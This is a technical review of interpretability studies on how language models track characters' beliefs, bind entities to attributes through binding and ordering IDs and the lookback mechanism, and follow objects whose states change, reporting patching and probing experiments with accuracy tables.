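In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to ordinary reading. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short, computer-generated stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls, the sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures, and both changes reverse by the end.

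Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 from the model's activations on the story without the question. The model therefore represents information about the mood before anyone asks for it. The probes did almost as well on a set of arbitrary concepts, with an error of 0.11, so a good readout doesn't require an orderly set of related concepts. The emotions did have structure. Distances between them in the ratings closely matched those in the activations (r = 0.92) and in human judgements from 1977 (r = 0.93).

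Bigelow and colleagues changed the model's ratings by adding a probe's direction to its activations, but only when they did so at seven layers at once, because later layers undid a change at a single layer. Adding the difference between average activations for high and low ratings worked at a single layer. Steering towards sadness also raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings. The ratings therefore depend on these activations, but the experiment can't test Bayesian updating. The stories have no emotion variable with known rules, so there is no exact posterior to compare with, and the model's own ratings serve as the standard. A belief state would also distinguish high confidence that a story is moderately sad from an even split between ratings of 0 and 10, which can both give an average rating of 5.

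Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in web text without choosing the hidden variable in advance. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, he looked for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as probabilities over a few hidden states would. He selected 13 candidates, whose corners seemed to represent things like grammatical person or formality. He then tested whether position within each shape predicts the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 passed on at least one of two sets of samples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

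That contrast could easily be due to chance. If the five passes had been distributed at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would still have failed about 29 percent of the time. A position in a triangle also takes two numbers to describe, so it may outperform a single feature just because it carries more information. Interventions were inconclusive too. The best candidate, for grammatical person, scored 0.42 at steering the text towards the intended corner, but one random group scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

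## Interventions in pretrained language models: the lookback mechanism

Researchers who build short stories from a template know who did what and who saw it, so they have reliable labels for hidden facts, which web text lacks. They can also change one detail, such as the order of two sentences, and predict how a hypothesised algorithm would respond. Prakash and colleagues used such stories to study how pretrained language models answer questions about a character's beliefs, and presented the results at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They call the algorithm they found a lookback. Their work builds on earlier research into binding, which is how a model records which items in a text belong together.

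### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

Suppose that, in a text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. That pairing exists only in the text, so the model can't have learned it in training. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same label, a binding ID, which doesn't depend on who or what they are. Under this proposal, the model answers a question about Bob by looking for the country with Bob's label.

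Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions in LLaMA-30B. First, if the activations at "France" contain only the country and its label, replacing them with those of the first country in another text should move Alice to the new country and leave Bob where he is. The model's answers changed as predicted. Second, if the model searches by label, an item's position in the text shouldn't matter. They altered the position signals of the two people until their apparent positions were swapped, and the answers hardly changed. Doing the same with the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general preference for later ones.

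The labels behave like vectors that the model adds to the item's own vector:

activation at an item = vector for the item + vector for its binding ID

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second label from 500 samples. They could swap two labels without changing the items themselves by adding this difference to one item's activations and subtracting it from the other's. The table gives the share of answers that were still correct for the original text.

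| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both pairs of labels restores the answers because the labels match again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels also partly carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and put back differences they had measured elsewhere. Differences from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for differences from the original task and about 31 percent, roughly chance, for random ones. However, in one question-answering format, the model didn't use binding IDs and attached the attribute directly to the entity.

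Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what such a label consists of. Their texts list seven objects in lettered boxes. One begins with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and the model must complete "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, they found a direction along which the boxes are arranged in the order they appear in the text. When they shifted the activation for Box Z along this direction, the answer changed from coffee to stone and then to map. Another shift gave the map again, and the next skipped the following object, a coat, and gave the string. The order therefore seems to be encoded on a continuous scale, with each object occupying a range of it.

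The study calls the encoded quantity an ordering ID. Adding filler words before the list had almost no effect on it, so it isn't the token's position. In a plain list, where the first object is in the first box, binding IDs and ordering IDs match. The study examined only activations in the question, so it doesn't show how the model stores the IDs in the list or which components use them.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) describe those components in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. On the same kind of task, they found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that alone matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent (chance is 14 percent). Some of these heads find the position of the right object, others pass this position to the last token, and a third group, the value fetchers, uses it to find and copy the object. When the researchers replaced the position heads' outputs with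 those from a different list, the model named the object at the corresponding place in the original list. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic did better on the task but used mostly the same heads in the same way.

This description probably fits the groups of heads better than it fits every head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had automated systems re-examine the circuit. The systems identified several value fetchers whose behaviour didn't consistently match the published description.

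### Address, pointer and payload

A lookback generalises what the value fetchers do. Prakash and colleagues describe it as follows.

1. A token early in the text holds a piece of reference information, such as "second character". This is the source reference.
2. Attention copies the reference to a token that also holds something worth retrieving. The copy is the address, and the information stored beside it is the payload.
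3. Attention copies the same reference to a later token, where it serves as the pointer.
4. A head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The QK-circuit finds the address that matches, and the OV-circuit brings the payload forward.

The pointer and the address can be different vectors, as long as their dot product is high after the head turns one into a query and the other into a key.

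An induction head also uses an address and a payload. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the address is the label "cat" stored at "sat", and the payload is the word "sat". The second "cat" needs no copied pointer because it is the same word as the first and can supply the query itself. In a lookback, the address and the pointer are both copies from a common source, so the later token can be unrelated to the earlier one, such as the colon after "Answer", and the reference can be abstract. Prakash and colleagues consider this a fundamental difference, although one could also see the lookback as a more general form of the same two-step circuit.

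### From the question to the drink

Prakash and colleagues call their set of stories CausalToM, where ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. They fill four templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. They built the set because existing tests were either too hard for the models or so tightly written that changing one element made the story incoherent.

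In the restaurant story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the hypothesis, the model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, so Bob is the first character and the cup is the second container. It then copies the IDs of the character and the container to the drink that goes with them. By the end of the story, the two drinks hold this information:

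| Token | Address for the binding lookback | Payload | Address for the answer lookback | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first container | first drink | first drink | "beer" |
| coffee | second character, second container | second drink | second drink | "coffee" |

When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model retrieves their IDs from the story and passes them to the final token, where they form the pointer "second character, second container". The binding lookback matches this pointer to the address at "coffee" and retrieves the payload, which is the ID "second drink". The answer lookback uses this ID as a new pointer, matches it to the address "second drink", also at "coffee", and retrieves the word "coffee".

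Going to the same token twice is less wasteful than it looks, because the two lookbacks do separate jobs. The binding lookback only has to work out who did what with which container, and the answer lookback works the same way whatever the question was about. None of the steps is specific to beliefs, so a model could use them equally well for a list of boxes.

### Testing each part of the algorithm

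Prakash and colleagues tested the hypothesis mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. They patched the residual stream one layer at a time and compared the output with the algorithm's prediction.

The decisive evidence for the answer lookback's pointer comes from patching in the final token's vector from the story whose right answer is "tea". Patching at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", while patching after layer 56 made it answer "tea". The tea story doesn't mention beer, so in the earlier layers the vector must have held an ID such as "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The answer lookback therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56.

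Patching only part of the vector gave the same result. To find that part, they broke down the activations from 500 prompts into singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions of variation, and trained a mask to select a small set of them. Because the training favors directions that produce the predicted output, success with the selected directions is less surprising than success with the whole vector, which involves no fitting.

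To test the addresses, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences of the story and left the rest unchanged, so that beer became the second drink, put in the second container by the second character. They took the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from this run and inserted them at the same words in the original run, which changed only the IDs. The pointer "second character, second container" now matched the address at "beer", and the model answered "beer". The effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38.

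That range is narrower than the algorithm implies. The answer lookback also needs an address at the drinks, and the swap gives "beer" the address "second drink", so the swap should redirect the answer until about layer 52. The paper doesn't explain why the effect weakens so early. Perhaps the answer lookback relies partly on a drink's position in the text, which swapping the vectors doesn't change.

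Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address come from a common source. The researchers replaced the vectors at the characters and containers with those from a story that introduces them in the opposite order, so that Carla became the first character and the cup the first container. If both copies come from these tokens, both should change and still match, so the answer should stay "coffee". If the researchers also freeze the vectors at the drinks, the addresses keep their old values while the pointer changes, and the answer should become "beer". As predicted, patches between layers 20 and 34 produced "beer" when the drink vectors were frozen, and mostly failed to when they were not. Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps follow the same logic, since changing one side broke the match and changing both restored it.

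| Layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Information that the patches locate | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Ordering IDs of characters and containers | Characters and containers |
| 33–38 | Addresses and payloads for the binding lookback | Drinks |
| 34–52 | Ordering ID of the right drink | Final token |
| 52–56 | Retrieval of the word | From the drink to the final token |

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is "first character, second container". No drink has this address, and the right answer is "unknown". The algorithm's pseudocode has no step for this case, so it doesn't explain where the word "unknown" comes from. The experiments show that the failed match affects the output. When Prakash and colleagues changed only the character's ID, so that the pointer matched an address, the output switched from "unknown" to a drink. It also switched when they changed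 the ID at the character's name in the question, which shows that the pointer reaches the final token through the question.

All these patches act on the residual stream, so they show that the IDs are present at both ends of a lookback, but not that an attention head compares them. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using lists of nine objects in boxes. For heads that tend to find the right box, they compared how the query interacts with the key of the box at the matching place in the order and with the keys of the other boxes. The difference isolates a two- or three-dimensional subspace where queries and keys for the same place line up.

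When Lee and colleagues swapped this part of the key between the correct box and another one, some of the attention moved to the other box. A separate subspace of nine or ten dimensions matched the name of the object. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that heads can match a pointer to an address by order, as a lookback requires. But order is only one of the things they match, as *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also points out. The two subspaces also leave part of the attention score unexplained in the example that Lee and colleagues break down.

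### When one character can see another

The visibility templates add two sentences after the story, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." This changes the right answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". But his ID still doesn't match the address at "coffee", so the model needs some way to connect him with what Carla did.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the tokens of the question and answer as a pointer. The lookback then brings information about the observed character to those tokens. If this information is Carla's ordering ID, the model can use it to search for "second character, second container" when the question is about Bob.

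The experiment used pairs of stories, one in which a character can't see the other character and one in which they can. Activations from the second story were patched into the first to find the layers at which the output would change from "unknown" to the drink.

| Tokens patched | Layers at which the output changes |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| Question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 on |

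Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch works alone, which Prakash and colleagues take as the sign of a lookback in progress. Patching only the sentence changes only the address, and patching only the question changes only the pointer, so in either case the two no longer match.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback. The same gap would appear if the model moved the information over several layers without any matching, because halfway through the transfer each place would hold only part of it. The combined patch would succeed under either explanation, because the visibility sentences come after the story and, under causal attention, the story's tokens can't contain information about them. Patching everything after the story therefore replaces all the information about visibility. There is also no output here like "beer", which would be hard to explain unless the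 model followed a pointer.

The payload is even less certain. With only two characters, the model's answer doesn't show whether the payload encodes "the observed character is Carla" or "the other character is visible", because both lead to the same answer. Prakash and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the sentence about the second character's action, to the first visibility sentence, or to both, and then reopened it one layer at a time. Every block reduced the effect. Up to about layer 15, this could be because the second visibility sentence still needs the characters' ordering IDs. But the effect stayed low beyond that layer, especially when both sources were blocked, so the second visibility sentence seems to receive something else from the earlier text. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload encodes the observed character's ordering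 ID.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele and Wen, 2026) also describes a lookback that depends on visibility. According to the paper, the model uses this lookback when it has to infer a belief from what a character could see, and binds the belief directly to the character when the text states it.

### Other stories and other models

A mechanism found in four templates might be specific to them, so Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories about true and false beliefs. In one test of the answer pointer, the original story had two possible states, "oat milk" and then "almond milk", and the right answer was "almond milk". They patched in the final token's vector from another story, in which the right answer, "thrilling plot", was the first state. The model then answered "oat milk". As in the restaurant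 example, the vector had carried over a position in the order rather than a word, this time between unrelated stories. The effect appeared between layers 33 and 51, almost the same range as before.

The visibility experiment gave a similar pattern. Patching the sentence about what the character sees worked up to layer 17, patching the question worked after layer 26, and patching both worked throughout. But BigToM stories don't allow all the necessary changes, so Prakash and colleagues couldn't repeat every experiment, and they call the results preliminary. The subspaces also differed considerably between the two sets of stories. The final token encodes the order of the right answer in both, but in different directions. This is a reason to be cautious about treating an ordering ID as a single code that the model uses everywhere, even though Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors partly transferred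 between tasks in another model.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct was one of only three models out of 15 tested that exceeded 80 percent accuracy both with and without the visibility sentences. The table shows the average accuracy of these three and a few others over ten runs of 100 stories.

| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
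| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model matches a Llama model five times as large, so size isn't the only factor. Without instruction tuning, the Qwen model does much worse, mainly on the stories with visibility sentences. Several models do far better on the basic story than on the one with visibility sentences, which fits the idea that visibility requires an additional step.

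Prakash and colleagues repeated the CausalToM experiments on the other two successful models and concluded that both use the same mechanism. They patched only whole vectors in these models, because searching for subspaces would have taken too much computing power. They didn't examine the models that did badly, so it is unknown whether those lack the lookbacks or have them but still make mistakes.

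Every experiment starts from questions the model answered correctly, so the results explain its successes but not its errors. With only 80 cases, even if a patch has the predicted effect in all of them, the true rate could be as low as about 96 percent.

Another limit is that the first character always handles the first container and the first drink, so the three IDs for one event always match. The model could instead give each event a single label and attach it to all three items, which would be closer to a binding ID, and most of the patches would probably have the same effect.

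Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B can represent an address with two separate indices, like the character and container in the binding lookback. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) tested them on passages that pair items in more than one way. In one example, Sean is from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, so "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation. In both models, the activations at such answers form a grid in a plane, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. When the researchers shifted the relation index in a question, the model's preference moved from the original answer to the one in the neighbouring cell.

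Prakash and colleagues also wrote stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three successful models could answer questions about these stories as long as no character saw another. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model whose activations they examined on these stories, the binding and answer lookbacks worked as before. This makes it unlikely that the pointer merely distinguishes one drink from "the other one". When the stories included visibility sentences, none of the three models answered consistently, so Prakash and colleagues couldn't test the visibility lookback or its payload with a third character.

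## Interventions in pretrained language models: many entities and changing states

The stories in CausalToM have two or three characters, and no container's contents change once someone has filled it. Longer lists and changing facts are harder to handle with an ordering ID. The tenth item in a list of twenty may be harder to tell apart from the eleventh than the first is from the second. An object's place in the order also doesn't show whether it is still in its original location.

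### Three ways to find an item

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied lists of up to 20 groups of items. A short example is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. At the last token before its answer, the model must hold some pointer to "tea", which could take three forms.

- In positional retrieval, the pointer is the group's place in the list, here "fourth". This is the ordering ID of the lookback.
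- In lexical retrieval, the pointer is the item named in the question, here "Tim", and the model fetches whatever goes with Tim.
- In reflexive retrieval, the pointer refers to the answer itself, here "tea", and leads back to the token it came from.

Causal attention makes reflexive retrieval useful. Suppose the question is who loves tea. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and a search for "tea" would find no matching address there. But the vector at "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim" as the model reads the list. When the model processes the question, it retrieves that pointer, then uses it at the last token to attend back to "Tim".

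To distinguish the three kinds of pointer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They patched the last token's vector from this prompt into the run on the original prompt. Each kind of pointer leads to a different answer.

| Pointer in the patched vector | Content | Answer from the original list |
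|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

The output "pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also produce it if the patched vector already held the finished answer. The researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the original list, such as "cod". Patching should then produce "cod" only if the vector held the finished answer, because a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the original list. In Gemma-2-2B, patching at the last layer before retrieval didn't produce the missing word, but patching one layer later did, so the earlier vector held a pointer.

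### How the mixture shifts

The study tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, positional retrieval almost entirely determined the answer when the pointer indicated the first or last group. When the pointer indicated a group in the middle, positional retrieval accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers were from groups near the indicated one, as if the pointer gave only an approximate position.

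The model compensates with lexical and reflexive retrieval, and how much it uses each depends on the answer's position in its group. If the answer comes last, as "tea" does after "Tim", the model mainly uses lexical retrieval. If it comes first, the model mainly uses reflexive retrieval, as we would expect from causal attention. In groups of three, the model uses both when the answer is in the middle.

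Longer lists also make longer prompts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until all the prompts were the same length. The pattern still depended on the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of padding, lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models tend to miss facts in the middle of long texts.

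They summarized the mixture in a formula that gives every group i a score:

score of group i = positional weight × bell curve around the indicated place + lexical weight (if i contains the named item) + reflexive weight (if i contains the indicated answer)

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. For new combinations of pointers, the formula fitted to Gemma-2-2B gave predictions with a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answers, where 1 means identical probabilities. A rule that always picks the exact place scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

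That comparison puts position at a disadvantage, because a rule that assigns all its probability to one group scores badly whenever the model spreads its probability across several. The bell curve alone, without the other two terms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, and the mixture is still clearly better. But the formula predicts averages over 150 interventions, so it can't show whether the model blends three pointers in every answer or follows different ones on different prompts.

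*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the blur. Zhou measured how the last token's vector changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding such averages to the vector for a new list of four facts with other names made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84 percent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36 percent. The rate for random directions was almost zero. The vectors for the different places in the list share a few dimensions, in which the first is well separated and later ones are close together, so a little noise is enough to move a vector from one place to a neighbouring one.

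Zhou also found that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The vectors for questions about people like Carol were closer to the pattern for the second fact in at least 96 percent of cases.

The balance between the three kinds of retrieval depends on the model's design. Most of the models in these studies use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Some newer models, called hybrids here, vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some of them. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching experiment on 22 models. Positional retrieval was the most common kind in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and in none of the nine hybrids. Its share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 percent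 in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in this part of the design. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens made no consistent difference. Removing RoPE from the other half as well cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. This is good causal evidence that one kind of hybrid reduces reliance on position, but it doesn't explain why Gemma-3, which keeps RoPE in every layer, also relies less on position. Training data may matter too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that a model trained only on text matched items almost entirely by position, while one also trained on images matched them mainly by content.

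All three kinds of retrieval match a pointer to something stored earlier, so these results are consistent with the lookback as a general pattern. But with long lists or in hybrid models, retrieval often relies mainly on something other than an ordering ID.

### Boxes whose contents change

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later sentences change the facts. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then give up to 12 instructions. In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the jar and a clock in Box 2. The instructions are to put the watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2 and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

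A model could keep a running record of all seven boxes and look up Box 1 at the end, or it could wait until the box is specified and then collect the relevant instructions. To distinguish these strategies, the researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the last token's vector in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained further on code. The global probes predicted where each object was, while the local probes predicted whether each object was in the box in question.

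For objects in the prompt, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. The last token therefore holds information about the relevant box but not a readable representation of all the boxes.

The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the objects in a prompt are not in any given box, so a probe that nearly always answers "absent" also scores well. Tang and colleagues report better measures for probes at three places in the prompt: recall, the share of objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are right.

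| Token that the probe reads (CodeLlama-13B) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last token | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the first and last rows, but precision is more than four times as high at the last token. This difference in precision is the stronger evidence that the model assembles the contents of a box only after the question names it. However, the probes on the instructions read only the final layer, whose output later tokens can't use, so they could miss a running record that exists in the middle layers and fades before the final layer. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by using another set of probes on the box numbers to predict which objects each box had gained or lost so far. These probes performed well on the current instruction,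 but close to chance on the accumulated record.

The model might still apply the changes one at a time at the last token, in successive layers. If so, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later layers. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence on questions that the models answered correctly. Probes for the earlier contents were less accurate than probes for the final contents, and their accuracy peaked in about the same layers. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel.

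### Putting an object in

Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" by patching the paths between attention heads. They found four groups of heads, which work in this order:

1. At "1" in the instruction, early heads read the phrase and record the watch's place in the order.
2. At "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers attend back to the earlier "1" and copy that place.
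3. At the last token, other heads fetch the place from the question.
4. Later heads use it to attend to "watch" and raise the score of that word.

This is close to the circuit that Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues found for lists in which nothing changes. For comparison, Tang and colleagues traced the circuit for an object that was in the box from the start, such as the peach. The two circuits share many heads in the last two steps but few in the first two. But replacing one circuit's first-step heads with the other's preserved much of the performance, so different heads seem to perform the same function. Both circuits also pass the place along in the same subspace. CodeLlama apparently handles "put" by adding an entry to the list rather than updating an existing one.

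### The global remove tag

Removal is harder to study because it makes a word not appear. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for an object with and without an instruction to remove it. Adding the instruction raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, but raised the removed object's score much less, so it dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, but less, when the instruction concerned a different box from the one in the question.

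They then trained probes to tell whether an object had never been in a box, was in it or had been removed from it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", both "jar" and "2" carried this information, and "2" carried it more clearly. To test which token the model uses, the researchers erased the directions that the probes read. Erasing them at "jar" made the model include the jar in its answer again, while erasing them at "2" had no effect.

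The signal that matters is a remove tag on the object, roughly "the jar is gone". The tag is global, since it doesn't specify which box the jar was removed from. In the original test this shortcut never leads to a wrong answer, because each object is in only one box and the instructions never remove an object that isn't there. Moving an object combines removing and adding it, with a remove tag on the object and a new entry for its destination.

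A model that uses a global tag should make specific mistakes, and Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations to look for them. In one situation, the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt includes an instruction to remove it from Box 0, where it has never been. This instruction should change nothing, so the hat is still in Box 3. But a model that marks the hat as gone will leave it out of Box 3. CodeLlama did so in 84 percent of cases.

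| Situation | Model | Object wrongly left out | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it was never in | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
| Removing one of two identical objects in different boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| Removing an object, then putting it into another box | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
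| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

General forgetfulness can't explain rates this high in CodeLlama, which named 83 percent of the right objects after an ordinary removal. The hat case has another possible explanation, though, because a person told to remove a hat from the wrong box might decide that the speaker had made a mistake and meant the hat in Box 3. The second situation avoids this problem because Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, so removing the one in Box 0 doesn't affect the other. Yet even the larger model omitted the pill in Box 3 in more than a quarter of cases.

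The repair erases the remove tag at the object's token, in a single layer, on prompts the model had failed. It brings back the object in most failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the tag causes them. The figures are for whichever layer worked best. In the third situation the repair usually fails in CodeLlama, probably because the model must also work out that the object was returned after it was removed. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails here, so its repair rate is based on only about three prompts.

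These results may depend on the prompt, which in most cases was only the description, without task instructions or examples. On questions where one to seven instructions affected the box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the full correct contents 26 to 56 percent of the time with that prompt, but 57 to 91 percent after two worked examples. Worked examples also changed some of the ranking effects in CodeLlama. A model that does the task well might use a better method of removal, and Tang and colleagues saw weak signs of a method that takes the box into account.

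### The conflict with the associative scan

The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on permutations combined updates through the layers. Tang and colleagues did not find this, and they suspect that the difference comes from the text. Their instructions name the objects, so the right answer is always somewhere in the prompt, and computing intermediate states is less necessary.

The structure of the task supports this explanation. To find the apple, a model needs only the last instruction that mentions it, which gives its new location. The task is therefore an overwritable memory, which in theory needs only a fixed number of layers, unlike the word problem on five objects.

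The layer-by-layer probes found no earlier states at the last position. This rules out the sequential algorithm but not a scan, which doesn't need to hold an earlier state there in any layer. The near-chance result for accumulated changes at the instructions is stronger evidence against a scan, because a scan would combine neighbouring instructions at those positions.

A direct test would give one pretrained model the same boxes with two kinds of instruction. "Move the apple to Box 1" names the object, whereas "swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1" doesn't. If the explanation is right, signs of composition should appear only when several swaps affect the box in question. Li and colleagues' prefix patching could then show whether the stretch of text that matters doubles from layer to layer. A model that can only retrieve should instead fail as the number of swaps grows.

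Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, study how language models track entities whose states change. In one of their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt says to swap the items of R and S, then asks what R contains. The model could update its record of both boxes when it reads the swap. Or it could keep the original record and, when asked about R, look up what the text first put in S.

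The evidence favours redirection in two Gemma and two Llama models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated Box R. Patching the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, mostly on one box, but patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size.

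These models relied on retrieval even though the swap named only boxes, so naming the objects is not the whole explanation. But a single swap needs only one redirection. Oh and Demberg also tried more boxes and an extra swap as a distraction, but they left chains of swaps that the model has to combine for future work. Retrieval and a scan differ most on such chains.

### When the current state isn't in the text

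Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested repeated changes of a simpler kind. Their models manage files, and the prompt first lists whether each file is locked or unlocked. Later messages report that a file's lock has flipped, but not its new state. The model has to work that out from the initial state and whether the number of flips is odd or even. This is a parity problem, which in theory needs very few layers.

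The researchers asked the models about each lock and measured how well the answers separated locked files from unlocked ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the answers tend to be reversed. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files that hadn't changed since the prompt last stated their lock, but 0.28 after an odd number of flips, because it was repeating the last value in the text. Linear probes on its activations also became less accurate after flips. Written reasoning raised the 0.28 to 0.77. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of flips, with or without reasoning.

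Qwen3-8B's actions agreed with its statements. The rules forbid moving a locked file, but in 122 pairs of prompts with one flip, the model moved the locked file 17 times and the unlocked file 4 times when it acted without reasoning. With reasoning, it moved the locked file 4 times and the unlocked file 37 times. This is probably the clearest sign that the model doesn't keep a running state by default. Retrieval gives the outdated value here, and neither a scan nor a count of flips corrects it.

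Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, examined what Qwen2.5-7B stores as it reads stories in which people carry objects between rooms. Liu took one vector from the model at the end of each sentence. A linear probe on that vector located only 42 percent of the objects. Liu then trained an external decoder to track where people were and who held what, carrying its estimate from one sentence to the next. The decoder located 98.1 percent of the objects, or 97.3 percent when it could not use later sentences.

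The most natural reading is that each vector contains a good record of what has just happened but a poor record of the overall situation, and that the decoder accumulates the information. Liu's main results come from one layer and one token per sentence, so the model could store more elsewhere. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern for facts that don't change: models reread an object's colour from its source when they need it, and probes at the object lose their small advantage within about 16 sentences of filler.

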